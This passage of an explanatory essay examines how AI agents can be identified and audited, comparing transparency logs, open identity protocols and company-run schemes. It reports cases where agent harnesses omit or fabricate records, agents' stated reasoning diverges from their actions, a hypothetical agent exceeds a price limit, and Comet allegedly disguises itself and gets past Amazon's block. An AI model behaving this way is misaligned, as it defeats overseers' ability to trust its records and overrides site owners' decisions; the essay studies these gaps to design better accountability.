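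*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the IETF standard that the auditing draft would use for its logs. The standard is mainly for records about software components, but its logs can hold any signed statement. The log's operator checks the signature, adds the statement and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof containing hashes like those above. Anyone who trusts the operator's key can check the receipt without contacting the log. The standard's sample receipt, for the last of eight entries, contains three hashes.

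If somebody alters record 3, C changes, and so do CD, ABCD and the top hash. But the log's operator could recalculate all of these hashes and sign the new top hash. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, outsiders can detect this only if they kept an earlier top hash. With that hash, they can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the current log contains all the earlier entries in the same order, with new entries only at the end. The design in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) already relied on auditors who challenge a logger they do not trust. If a company keeps a hash tree on its own servers and never gives anyone the top hash, outsiders still have to trust that it hasn't altered the records.

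Registration has limits even with an honest operator. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it proves who issued a statement but not whether the statement is true. An issuer may also register some statements and withhold others. They advise relying parties to reject any statement that has no receipt from a log they trust. The airline could therefore refuse an order until the agency had registered the delegation behind it, but it could not make the agency register anything else.

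The log may hold only a hash of each record, which keeps the traveller's itinerary private, although the log can still reveal which companies she dealt with. Someone then has to keep the record itself elsewhere, because nobody can recover a deleted order from its hash.

### Who writes the record

A log can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company similar to a law firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Three parties keep logs: the agent, the authorisation server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

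For one email, all three logs contain the same recipient and attachment hash, so the auditor can confirm the approval. For another, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval. This email alone disproves the company's claim. In a third case, the agent's log passes every signature check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four. Without another record, the auditor can't tell whether the fourth came from the agent or from a person using the same account.

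Zhao then proves more generally that no test of an agent's own log can rule out an omitted action. An agent that sends only approved emails in a month produces the same log as one that also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out. Signatures don't help, because a missing entry has no signature to check. A single violation can therefore disprove a claim of good conduct, but supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any violation.

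Kühlewind and Birkholz allow an agent's own host to write the agent's audit records, provided that either an independent recorder or a transparency log guards against collusion. Registering a record in the log stops the host from changing it later, but only an independent recorder can reveal what the host never recorded.

Independent recorders appear to be rare. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in all of them only the harness, the program that drives the model, wrote the record. When AI models and a panel of people read records of agents' runs, they could identify what went wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Comparing the record with a second one kept outside the harness revealed what the harness had left out or added. According to Zhao, a hash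 chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log caught all 28.

The law does not yet determine who should keep that second log. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. But Zhao points out that the Act's article on logging does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

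It also matters whether the records contain evidence or opinions. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with its own agent, and planted a fault at one of the first five steps. An AI auditor then had to find the fault. When no agent had suspected the faulty step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases from the agents' reports and in 60.3% from the original documents. Random guessing would have found it in 20%. When working from the reports, the auditor mostly picked one of the suspects the agents had named.

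Deleting the line in each report where the agent named its suspect raised accuracy in those cases to 45.2%. But it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had suspected the right step. These figures come from small models, and when a different model ran the supply chain, the auditor did about equally well overall with reports as with documents. For the flight booking, it is safer to keep the orders themselves along with any accusations, since the agency's agent has an obvious reason to blame the airline.

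### What the architecture cannot settle

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a service may refuse to record what happened. If the airline refused, the trail would stop at r4, and an auditor could see that something was missing but not what it was. The traveller would still have her ticket and card statement as evidence. She would have no similar evidence if her agent had passed her home address to a company that kept no record of receiving it.

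They also offer no defence if all the operators collude. The three companies and whoever runs the store could agree on a false story before registering it, and the transparency log would then preserve it. A copy of the original request on the traveller's device might be the only evidence against them.

The architecture also does not solve alignment, the problem of making the model behind an agent pursue the aims its user intended. The records can show that the agency's agent ignored the price limit, but not why it did or whether it will do so again. The agent's written reasoning may not explain the choice either. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

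### A vendor's log and a log that outsiders can check

The vendor's own log is enough for many purposes. The vendor can record whatever its engineers find useful, in any format, and search it quickly when something breaks. The log is not enough when the vendor is a party to a dispute, because outsiders see only the entries that the vendor chose to write, keep and hand over.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a compromise in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. They concede that this requires more trust in each operator than an independent store would. Still, the airline would hold a copy of r4 from the day of the booking, so the agency could not later alter the record undetected.

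Whichever arrangement companies choose, outsiders can check the records only if the companies use certain shared formats. In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2025) described existing agent logs as "proprietary, vendor-specific". Some of these formats already exist, but Kühlewind expects that the record format will have to be developed.

| Shared format | What an outsider needs it for | State in late 2026 |
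|---|---|---|
| Fields of the four record types | Reading different companies' records in the same way | Drafts only |
| Delegation chain | Comparing the authority an agent received with what it passed on | OAuth tokens can carry a simple chain; a matching format for records is missing |
| Header for the trace identifier | Finding one task's records in several stores | A W3C format links requests, but not identity or authority |
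| Log receipts | Checking that a record existed and has not changed | An IETF standard; rules for agents' records are missing |
| References to attestation evidence | Checking what software was running | An IETF architecture from 2023; rules for citing evidence in records are missing |

Shared formats make a second log useful, but a vendor could adopt every format in the table and still be the only party that keeps a log.

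### From a piece of work to its owner

The same records can show who must answer for something an agent made, such as a contract or a piece of code. In an early version of their format, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combined information about who produced code with information about the session in which they produced it. The later draft labels each contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A customer with faulty code needs someone to complain to, so an "AI" label has to be traceable to a responsible party. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele hold that this party is ultimately a person or an organisation, and the IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* requires records to include the human principal, the person for whom the agent acts.

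In Zhao's email case, the gateway calculates a hash of each attachment as it leaves, and the approval on the authorisation server contains the same hash. An auditor who has the file can recalculate the hash, find the approval, and see whose account gave it. This works only for an exact copy, because changing even a comma changes the hash.

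## The case for an open protocol under a neutral standards body

Supporters of an open protocol want agents to identify themselves and record their actions in formats that, like email's, any company can implement and no company owns. Their best-known ally is Vint Cerf, who worked with Bob Kahn in the 1970s to design TCP/IP, the protocols that let separate computer networks exchange data. The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity* reports that in July 2026 Cerf joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, the Identity Digital division developing DNSid.

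Vinton Cerf thinks the internet lacks an accountability layer, a shared way to find out what authority an agent has, where it got that authority and who answers for it. InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026) summarises an interview in which he warned that agents built on different models may negotiate in ordinary language, misread each other and spend someone's money by mistake. The article lists three remedies: audit trails that would hold up in court, a person or company that is always liable, and common standards for agents from different developers.

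Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn opened TCP/IP to everyone because they could not predict who would need it. In *Vint Cerf on why TCP/IP was never patented*, an interview with Tomé (2026), Cerf asks, "Who will our allies be 25 years from now?" He wasn't talking about AI agents, but their suppliers are also hard to predict. Perplexity's Comet led HUMAN Security's figures in June and had fallen far behind by October.

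The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a membership body that develops identity standards, says that central identity systems break down when agents from different organisations deal with each other. It proposes KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"), which is a specification despite its name. Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, donated it in March 2026, according to DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).

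Under KYA-OS, an agent has a decentralised identifier (DID). The holder of a DID proves control of it with a private key instead of a company account. The user grants permission through a signed credential that includes the limits of that permission. In the flight booking, the traveller's assistant could show the airline a credential for one economy ticket up to €200, and the airline could check the signature without a prior arrangement with the assistant's maker.

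KYA-OS has three levels. Level 1 accepts the identifiers and tokens that companies already use, level 2 requires DIDs, signed delegation and revocation, and level 3 adds permanent audit records. Level 1 makes it easy to start, but an agent can meet it while its identity still depends on a company's login system, the dependence DIF wants to end.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue against a central registrar because it needs everyone's trust and something stable to register, while people can copy, split or shut down agents in moments, on platforms that don't trust each other. They propose that each agent derive its identifier from its own public key and record it on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly. The entry would also include a fingerprint of the agent's model and the name of an accountable owner.

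A further check compares the agent's behaviour with its past record, to catch an owner or attacker who secretly swaps the model. In Ramil and colleagues' worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alert when the response time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds). It would catch a substitute that takes 280 milliseconds but miss one that takes 230. They did not test a running system, and they concede that their proposed system could show who is liable but could not make that person pay more than the money locked up in advance.

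### How much has to be open

Ramil and colleagues argue that everything should be open, including the registry. Anyone can add an agent without approval, and no company keeps the list. They expect the blockchain's fee for each registration to make mass registration prohibitively expensive. That seems optimistic, since a fraudster who expects to steal thousands can cover the fee from the proceeds, while a hobbyist has to pay it out of pocket.

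In the modest version, only the formats and the rules for checking them must be open. Companies, governments or consortia may run registries on their own terms, as long as there are several and operators can move between them. The draft *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) comes close to this. Its text is in the public domain, and it lets a user, a service or a consortium run the registry.

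The registry is still powerful. For sensitive actions, Singla requires the relying party to check with the registry at every interaction that the agent is still valid. This lets the registry stop a hijacked agent quickly, but also lets it stop an honest one and see where every agent does business.

### No company's accounts reach both sides

The argument Cerf and DIF rely on most goes like this:

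1. Agents carry out tasks that involve companies with no earlier relationship.
2. A company's account system covers only its own customers and partners.
3. Therefore no company's account system can identify everyone involved in such a task, and the companies need a format they can all read.

The first premise is more a forecast than a description, since most agents today work inside a single company's systems, according to The Next Web. The second premise could also fail if a few companies grow large enough to have accounts with nearly everyone. By HUMAN Security's count, Meta and OpenAI already send most agent requests, so an airline could recognise most of its agent visitors through agreements with those two companies.

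Sine (2026) replies in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that such arrangements would produce private silos, where one company's agents work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. That is a good reason to dislike the outcome, but it doesn't show that it is unworkable. The argument also supports a common format, but it doesn't show that a neutral body must own it, since a large company could publish the format and keep control over changes to it.

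A common format also does not make strangers trust each other. DIF's claim that KYA-OS needs no prior coordination is true of checking a signature, but the airline must still decide whether to believe the signer.

### The accused should not keep the only record

1. An operator in a dispute has a motive to change or omit records.
2. Outsiders can catch this only if they have other evidence and can read it alongside the operator's records.
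3. Therefore the records should be in formats that outsiders can check, and somebody other than the operator should hold a copy.

Ihsanullah notes that an auditor may ask who was responsible for a financial report months after the agent that signed it has shut down. If only the platform that ran the agent can answer, the answer may disappear when the platform changes its systems. In DNSid, any party may run the log of an agent's history, because the entries carry signatures that the log's operator can't forge.

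An open format does not by itself create the second copy, and Dai, Yang and colleagues found no second copy in any of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined. A court can also order a company to hand over its private log and explain the format. But the traveller who paid €900 for a €200 ticket is unlikely to sue over €700 if she needs an expert to read the evidence, so open formats probably matter most in small disputes.

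DNSid also has a large exception. When a platform hosts agents for its users, Ihsanullah makes the platform the accountable party and relies on its internal audit trail to show which user was responsible. If most agents run on a few large platforms, anyone trying to establish which user gave an order will often depend on a record that the platform keeps about itself.

### Small operators need a way in

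1. A company that decides which agents count as recognised can turn away its rivals' agents.
2. Small companies, and people who run agents on their own computers, have little power to contest a refusal.
3. Therefore recognition should not depend on a rival's permission.

Wei Chen of the network company Infoblox promised "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper" in the Linux Foundation's announcement of the Agent Name Service (ANS). Channel Post MEA's *Infoblox and GoDaddy Support Open Standards* reports that the two companies have also said that operators should control their agents' identities, and that relying parties should base trust on evidence anyone can audit instead of a company's private reputation scores.

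A registrar or registry can suspend a domain name, and the agent would lose its identity with it, so "no gatekeeper" is an overstatement. But an operator does gain a choice of registrars, most of which have no reason to care whether its agent competes with Meta's.

The greater difficulty is that an operator's right to identify itself doesn't oblige anyone to serve it. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer will show who is making a request but not whether to accept it. An airline could verify every signature and still admit only ten large companies. A new operator has no record, and neither does a scammer who registered a domain this morning, so a cautious airline may refuse both. An open protocol allows relying parties to deal with unknown operators but can't make them do so. The case for it therefore depends on their being willing to, perhaps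 at first only for searches and small purchases.

### Outsiders find flaws

1. Designers overlook mistakes in their own work.
2. Outsiders can look for those mistakes only in a design they can read.
3. Therefore a published design is likely to end up with fewer of them.

The April version of Singla's public draft specifies that an agent's identifier ends in 32 characters, but its instructions produce 64, because the hash is 32 bytes long and each byte is written as two characters. One programmer might keep the first 32 characters and another the last 32, which would give the same agent two identifiers.

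The draft *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) keeps only eight characters of the hash, which allows about 4.3 billion identifiers (16⁸). With about 77,000 agents, there is an even chance that two of them share an identifier.

The blockchain paper contains a subtler error. To give an owner time to withdraw an agent's authority, Ramil and colleagues make large trades wait for 64 blocks (additions to the ledger), or about 13 minutes. Their proof assumes that a withdrawal sent at any point during the wait will take effect before the trade. But a withdrawal needs about 20 blocks to become final, so one sent at block 50 would take effect at block 70, six blocks too late. In their own worked example, they acknowledge that a withdrawal at block 50 might come too late.

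Publishing a specification lets anyone look for errors like these, but it helps only if people review and discuss the draft. Hoyland's objection to Web Bot Auth came up at a working group meeting, in front of people who knew the subject, and the next year's draft partly addressed it. A company can also pay experts to examine a closed design, perhaps more carefully than volunteers would, but relying parties would then have to accept the company's account of what the experts found. In either case, a badly written program can still put people at risk, even if the specification is flawless.

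### Many drafts do not make a standard

Critics can reply that there is no open protocol to adopt, only proposals. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF's standard notice on each one says that it lasts at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". Fane's draft lists three others called "Agent Identity Protocol" and describes the abbreviation AIP as contested. Slides from a June workshop of the ITU (2026), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, list at least ten proposals at the IETF alone for identifying or finding agents.

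The designs also differ in substance:

| Design | An agent's identifier | Who keeps the list |
|---|---|---|
| DNSid (Ihsanullah) | A domain name | Domain registries and registrars |
| KYA-OS (Decentralized Identity Foundation) | A DID, or an existing login identifier at level 1 | Depends on the identifier chosen |
| Blockchain registry (Ramil and colleagues) | A DID derived from the agent's key | The computers that run the blockchain |
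| AIP (Singla) | A DID of the draft's own type | A user, a service or a consortium |
| OpenA2A AIP (Fane) | At the highest level, a DID of another type | A registry that also acts as root authority |

Four of the five designs use DIDs, two of them only at their higher levels, but that doesn't make them compatible. A site that can look up Singla's identifiers needs additional software to look up Fane's, and the two drafts describe an agent's permissions in different vocabularies. A large company can afford to support all five designs, but a small one probably can't, so having several open designs could hurt the small operators that openness is supposed to help.

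Supporters answer that competition is normal at this stage. Cerf expects the design that works to win, as he says happened with TCP/IP. Some of the work also has more standing than a lone author's draft. Web Bot Auth belongs to an IETF working group, so the people who wrote it can't change it as they like. Flanagan (2026) recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that two more working groups dealt with agent identity at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, and that Kühlewind's auditing proposal got the session that the IETF had refused it in July. A session only lets participants discuss whether to start work. The critics are right that no open standard yet covers the whole problem, but that is a reason to merge the drafts and doesn't show that a closed system would be better.

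### Who would profit

Several of the most vocal advocates sell domain names or related services. Identity Digital would gain if operators took Ihsanullah's advice to register a separate domain for each agent. At $10 a year per domain, a company with 1,000 agents would pay $10,000 a year for names it could create at no extra charge under a domain it already owns. GoDaddy, where Sine is chief strategy and legal officer, also sells domains. In November 2025, GoDaddy (2025) still described ANS as "the company's trusted identity naming system", seven months before the Linux Foundation announced its plan to take on the project.

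Some claims about ANS reflect the interests of those making them. ANS records only the software version that the supplier declares, but Sine writes that it lets every business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The newsletter Open Source Watch called ANS "more of a roadmap than reality".

Innovation Labs says it won't hold DNSid's registration data, which addresses the worry about one company controlling the list but not about who sells the names. But the case for openness doesn't depend on these companies. The proposal by Ramil and colleagues needs no domain names. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues for open standards because merchants need proof that a person approved a purchase. The narrower recommendation that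 every agent should have its own domain deserves more suspicion.

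## The case for identity run by companies

A company that wants to identify agents can write its own rules, hire people to check applicants, and correct rules that turn out badly, all without waiting for a dozen open drafts to merge. Cloudflare, the card networks and Meta have each done some version of this.

The advantage is greatest when something goes wrong. Under Web Bot Auth alone, a site may keep accepting a stolen key for a day. If the booking agency reported the theft to Cloudflare, which checks signatures for its customers' sites, Cloudflare could remove the agency's agent from its list within minutes. Every site that relies on that list would then stop admitting the thief, without the agency having to contact hundreds of companies.

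A company can also refuse people, which a signature protocol can't do. It can ask who is applying, watch how their agent behaves, and expel it.

Operators that join a company-run identity system usually also accept a contract. Card networks have long worked this way. Banks join on the network's terms and bind merchants to them, and a cardholder can dispute a charge through her bank without going to court. The traveller with the unwanted business-class ticket might well get her money back sooner by disputing the charge than by relying on a perfect audit trail.

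### Marlinspike's argument against federation

Moxie Marlinspike makes the best-known general argument for central control in *Reflections* (2016). Marlinspike led the encrypted messaging app Signal and had once expected to make it federated, so that different organisations could run their own servers and exchange messages through a shared protocol, as they do with email. He gave up the idea because "once you federate your protocol, it becomes very difficult to make changes".

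His evidence was that the protocols for email, chat and much else on the internet had barely changed since the late 1990s. XMPP, an open protocol for instant messaging, allows extensions, but an extension is little use until nearly everyone installs it. If one person's program lacks video, nobody can make a video call to that person, and callers can't be sure in advance what will work. WhatsApp, by contrast, used a single software update to give more than a billion people end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

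The argument carries over to agents fairly well. Suppose engineers add a feature to Web Bot Auth that warns every site at once about a stolen key. Under an open protocol, the airline would be protected only after installing the feature, and many sites would take years to do so. Cloudflare could install it on its own servers and protect all its customers at once. According to Cloudflare's *AI bots*, the company is already moving from one-time checks of automated visitors to continuous evaluation of their behaviour. It did not need a standards body's consent to make this change.

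A developer heavily involved in XMPP wrote on an IETF mailing list (2016) that Marlinspike had "some valid points, but his conclusions are very self-serving". By then, the federated network Matrix had built its encryption on Signal's method, partly in the hope of connecting to Signal one day, as its developers recalled in *On privacy versus freedom* (2020). A federated service can therefore have modern encryption, though this doesn't show that such a service can introduce it as quickly as WhatsApp did.

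Agent identity also differs from messaging. Signal controls both the app and the servers. Cloudflare controls how signatures are checked but not the agents that make them, so changing what an agent must send still requires work by every operator.

Marlinspike accepted that users of a central service give up some control, but he thought two things limited the damage. People could switch apps easily because they kept their phone numbers and address books, and anyone unhappy with a service built on open-source software could run their own copy. Neither would help an agent's operator much. The operator can take its web address and keys to another provider, but not its place on the first provider's list. A copy of Cloudflare's software would also be little use without the sites that act on Cloudflare's decisions.

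He observed that although he ran his own email server, nearly every message he sent or received had Gmail at the other end. An open identity protocol could likewise end up with one company checking most agents' identities.

The argument is strongest for the parts of an identity system that have to keep changing, such as deciding which behaviour counts as abuse. It is weaker for the format of a signature, because leaving it unchanged for ten years would do much less harm.

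### What the companies have built

Cloudflare keeps separate lists of verified bots and signed agents. Verified bots, such as search engine crawlers, work for their owners, while signed agents generally take instructions from end users. Lee's *The age of agents* introduced signed agents in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy and run on a platform that signs the agent's requests with Web Bot Auth. Operators apply through a form on Cloudflare's website.

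The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, the open-source tool Goose, and two services that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also sells a remote browser and classified it as a signed agent. It therefore decides whether to approve applications from competitors, although it approved two of them in the first group. A listing doesn't oblige any site to serve the agent, because Cloudflare's customers set their own rules for each kind of visitor.

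Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa and Cloudflare launched in October 2025, lets merchants check which agent sent each request, according to poppy.md's comparison of agent protocols, *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). Mastercard's Agent Pay, a similar programme announced in April 2025, requires agents to register with Mastercard and pass its checks before they can make payments. The card networks have an advantage over Cloudflare because they already have rules about who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong.

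The large cloud companies identify the agents that run on their own services. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes how Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a remote browser for agents, at first signed every customer's requests with one shared key. A site that sees only the shared key can't block one badly behaved customer without blocking all of them. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is aimed more at a company's internal systems, and gives agents entries in the directory the company already uses for its employees.

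#### Personal Agent Protocol

The newest system, Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy", comes from Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. They have moved much faster than any standards body. They announced Poppy on 6 October 2026, published a first draft three days later, and released version 1.0 within seven weeks of the announcement. By then, according to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page listing posts by its co-founder, the protocol was turned on for everyone who uses Meta's agent Muse and for every merchant on the shopping platform Shopify.

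The documentation on the Personal Agent Protocol website describes how a visit works. If the airline took part, it would go roughly like this:

1. The airline publishes a file, `poppy.json`, at a fixed location on its website. The file tells agents how to sign users in and which services they can use.
2. The traveller's assistant reads the file. If the airline allows it, any agent may search for fares without signing in.
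3. To see her bookings, the traveller signs in on the airline's own page, so the assistant never needs her password. She chooses whether it may view her account, make changes, or both.
4. The assistant receives a token and uses it until she or the airline revokes its access. The airline can also insist on her approval before each purchase.

These permissions are coarse. Permission to make changes would not by itself stop the assistant from spending more than €200, though a request for approval would give the traveller a chance to notice the €900 fare. The airline may also let an agent log in with her password, in which case she has to trust the agent with it.

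Unlike Cloudflare's system, Poppy has no central list of approved agents, so each company decides which ones to allow. Anyone may use the specification under the Apache License, a standard open-source licence that also covers contributors' patents. A working group now exists, but Sierra and Meta remain the protocol's backers. Google gave up more control over its Agent Payments Protocol by transferring ownership to the FIDO Alliance, as it explained in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

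In terms of the six senses of "open", these systems do well on the specification and badly on the list:

| System | Where it is open | Where it is closed | Who admits an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's signed agents | Public signature format, free to build, several implementations, changes go through the IETF | Cloudflare keeps the list and writes the admission policy; a listing can't move elsewhere | Cloudflare, then each site |
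| Visa and Mastercard programmes | Both draw on the same public signature format, which other companies also implement | Each network sets its own rules and keeps its own list; enrolment in one doesn't count in the other | The card network, then each merchant |
| Amazon AgentCore and Microsoft Entra Agent ID | They use public formats such as Web Bot Auth and OAuth | The provider controls the product, and an agent's entry stays there when its operator leaves | The customer inside its own systems; each site outside them |
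| Personal Agent Protocol | Public specification, free to build, several companies use it, no central list | Sierra and Meta lead the work; a user who changes agents has to grant access again | Each company the agent visits |

Companies, like standards bodies, can produce a confusing set of rival drafts. poppy.md counts seven overlapping agent protocols, backed by different groups of companies, and predicts that some will merge or fade. One of them, from Decagon and Instinct, appeared on the same day as Poppy and addresses the same problem of consent. However, a company with as many users as Meta can make its own version matter very quickly.

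### Web Bot Auth was in use before it was a standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cloudflare proposes Web Bot Auth, and within weeks its own remote browser is signing live requests |
| August 2025 | Cloudflare opens its signed-agents list |
| October 2025 | Vercel, Shopify and Visa have implementations, and Amazon is trying the protocol in AgentCore Browser |
| November 2025 | Participants at an IETF working group meeting ask the proposers to define the problem |
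| September 2026 | The working group adopts the draft |

The proposal took sixteen months to be adopted, but sites could check real agents for nearly all of that time. Supporters of company-run identity can fairly call this their best evidence. If Cloudflare had waited for agreement at the IETF, sites would have spent those months relying on User-Agent headers, which anyone can copy.

The speed made the draft harder to change. Jonathan Hoyland raised his objection about copied public keys in November, when several large companies had already built the protocol into their products, so a fix means asking all of them to change their software. The history also fits a mixed approach better than a purely private one, since Cloudflare published its design, let competitors build it, and then passed change control to a body where outsiders can object, but kept the list.

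### The gatekeeper dispute

The list provoked the critics. In an essay summarised in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, positiveblue argues that the web doesn't need gatekeepers and that Cloudflare's pitch "sounds like safety but it's a wolf in sheep's clothing". The objection is that builders must apply to one company for permission, which makes the system a vendor's approval process rather than a protocol like email.

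Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, makes a milder argument. He accepts that signing each request is the right long-term foundation, but asks whether the design is "a product moat wrapped in a standard". He argues that it makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp", meaning that Cloudflare both judges agents and provides their route to sites.

Cloudflare's earlier blocking of AI crawlers drew similar complaints. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* predicted that large companies would pay for access while academic researchers and small start-ups lost it. Signed agents raise the same worry about small operators.

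In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a registry format that in effect replies to these critics, though it didn't mention them. Each registry is a text file listing the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write one and put it on a public website or send it as an email attachment. For instance, a university could list research agents, and a trade association could list booking agents. A site can load several lists at once, and Cloudflare supplied demonstration software that does this. Cloudflare said its aim was an "open curation ecosystem" that would not lock in customers or small sites.

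The company also proposed a contact card for each agent, giving its operator's name, an address for complaints and its expected request rate. A site could use these details to decide for itself which agents to admit. By default, it would admit all of them and act only against those that caused trouble, much as many sites treat network addresses.

This answers part of the objection. Nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to sign requests or publish a list, and a site that runs its own server can ignore Cloudflare's choices. But this doesn't help an operator that Cloudflare has rejected if the sites it wants to visit use only Cloudflare's list, no matter how many other registries vouch for its agent. Cloudflare's share of the web is large, and most customers of any security service probably keep the default settings.

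In October 2025, Cloudflare was still working on letting customers use outside registries in its own products. Whether customers can now choose one as easily as Cloudflare's own list is a better test of the promise than the file format. It also matters whether Cloudflare gives rejected operators reasons and lets them appeal to somebody else. It has since let applicants edit their submissions and track their status, which is useful, but Cloudflare still decides which operators to accept. Its commercial interest in the outcome is growing, because it also plans to sell agents a wallet that combines payments with a verifiable identity.

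### Amazon, Comet and Muse

Even a perfect list would leave open who decides whether a recognised agent may enter. Amazon has fought over this with two companies.

Perplexity's browser Comet can shop inside a customer's own Amazon account. It clicks buttons and fills in forms as a person would, so people can use it on a site whether or not the site wants them to, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it act transparently. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Marlinspike admired central services for their ability to update every user at once. If Amazon is right,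 Perplexity used that ability to override a site's decision.

IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* interprets the letter as allowing Comet on the site if it identified itself. But Amazon's terms confine agents to the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Even if it had identified itself, Comet could have looked at products but not bought them from a customer's account. Perplexity would have had to give up the feature it was advertising, which is a strong reason not to identify an agent.

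In March 2026, a federal district court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. They therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

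The ruling is narrow. The judges declined to set general rules for agents or to decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. MLex (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

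Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon from the agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints: Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had addressed the concern about login details when it launched Muse, saying the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

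That is a reasonable principle, but Amazon isn't neutral, because it has shopping assistants of its own. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If Amazon objected only to agents that disguise themselves, it should welcome one that signs its requests.

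On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The case is back in the district court, and no ruling on the new complaint had been reported by early December 2026. More than a year after first objecting to Comet, Amazon still has no final judgment, so an operator that breaks its contract may not face consequences quickly.

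For now, a site can refuse an agent it recognises, but may struggle to use the hacking law against the agent's maker. Meta seems to have accepted that sites can refuse agents. The protocol it announced with Sierra sixteen days after the Muse block lets each company decide which agents to admit, and would let Amazon keep Muse out.

The position of customers is less clear. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue users, since the court held that they were the ones who accessed Amazon's computers. He warns that people could face serious legal risk simply by failing to check whether each site they visit allows their agent.

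## The case for identity required or issued by public authorities

Companies that run identity systems still need the courts when somebody ignores their rules. Amazon could rewrite its terms and block Perplexity's Comet browser, but it had to ask a judge to make Perplexity stop. Supporters of public control conclude that if accountability depends on the law anyway, the law should determine who has to be identifiable.

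Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the people who most need identifying. Honest operators sign their agents' requests because they want sites to recognise them. Fraudsters don't want to be recognised, and neither do companies whose agents would lose access by identifying themselves, as Comet would have on Amazon. A standards body can't punish either group, but a state can fine a company for running unidentified agents or make it pay for the damage they do.

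Criminals ignore registration laws too, and can work from countries that don't enforce them. But states have more power over the businesses that criminals need, such as banks, hosting companies and telephone networks. US law, for example, already makes telephone companies authenticate callers' numbers. So a duty to identify agents would probably have to fall on relying parties and intermediaries as well as operators.

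### Requiring, choosing and running

A state could do three separate jobs. The first is to require that someone be able to find an agent's operator, without specifying how. The booking agency might then comply with a signed request and a company registration number, or by joining a card network's programme.

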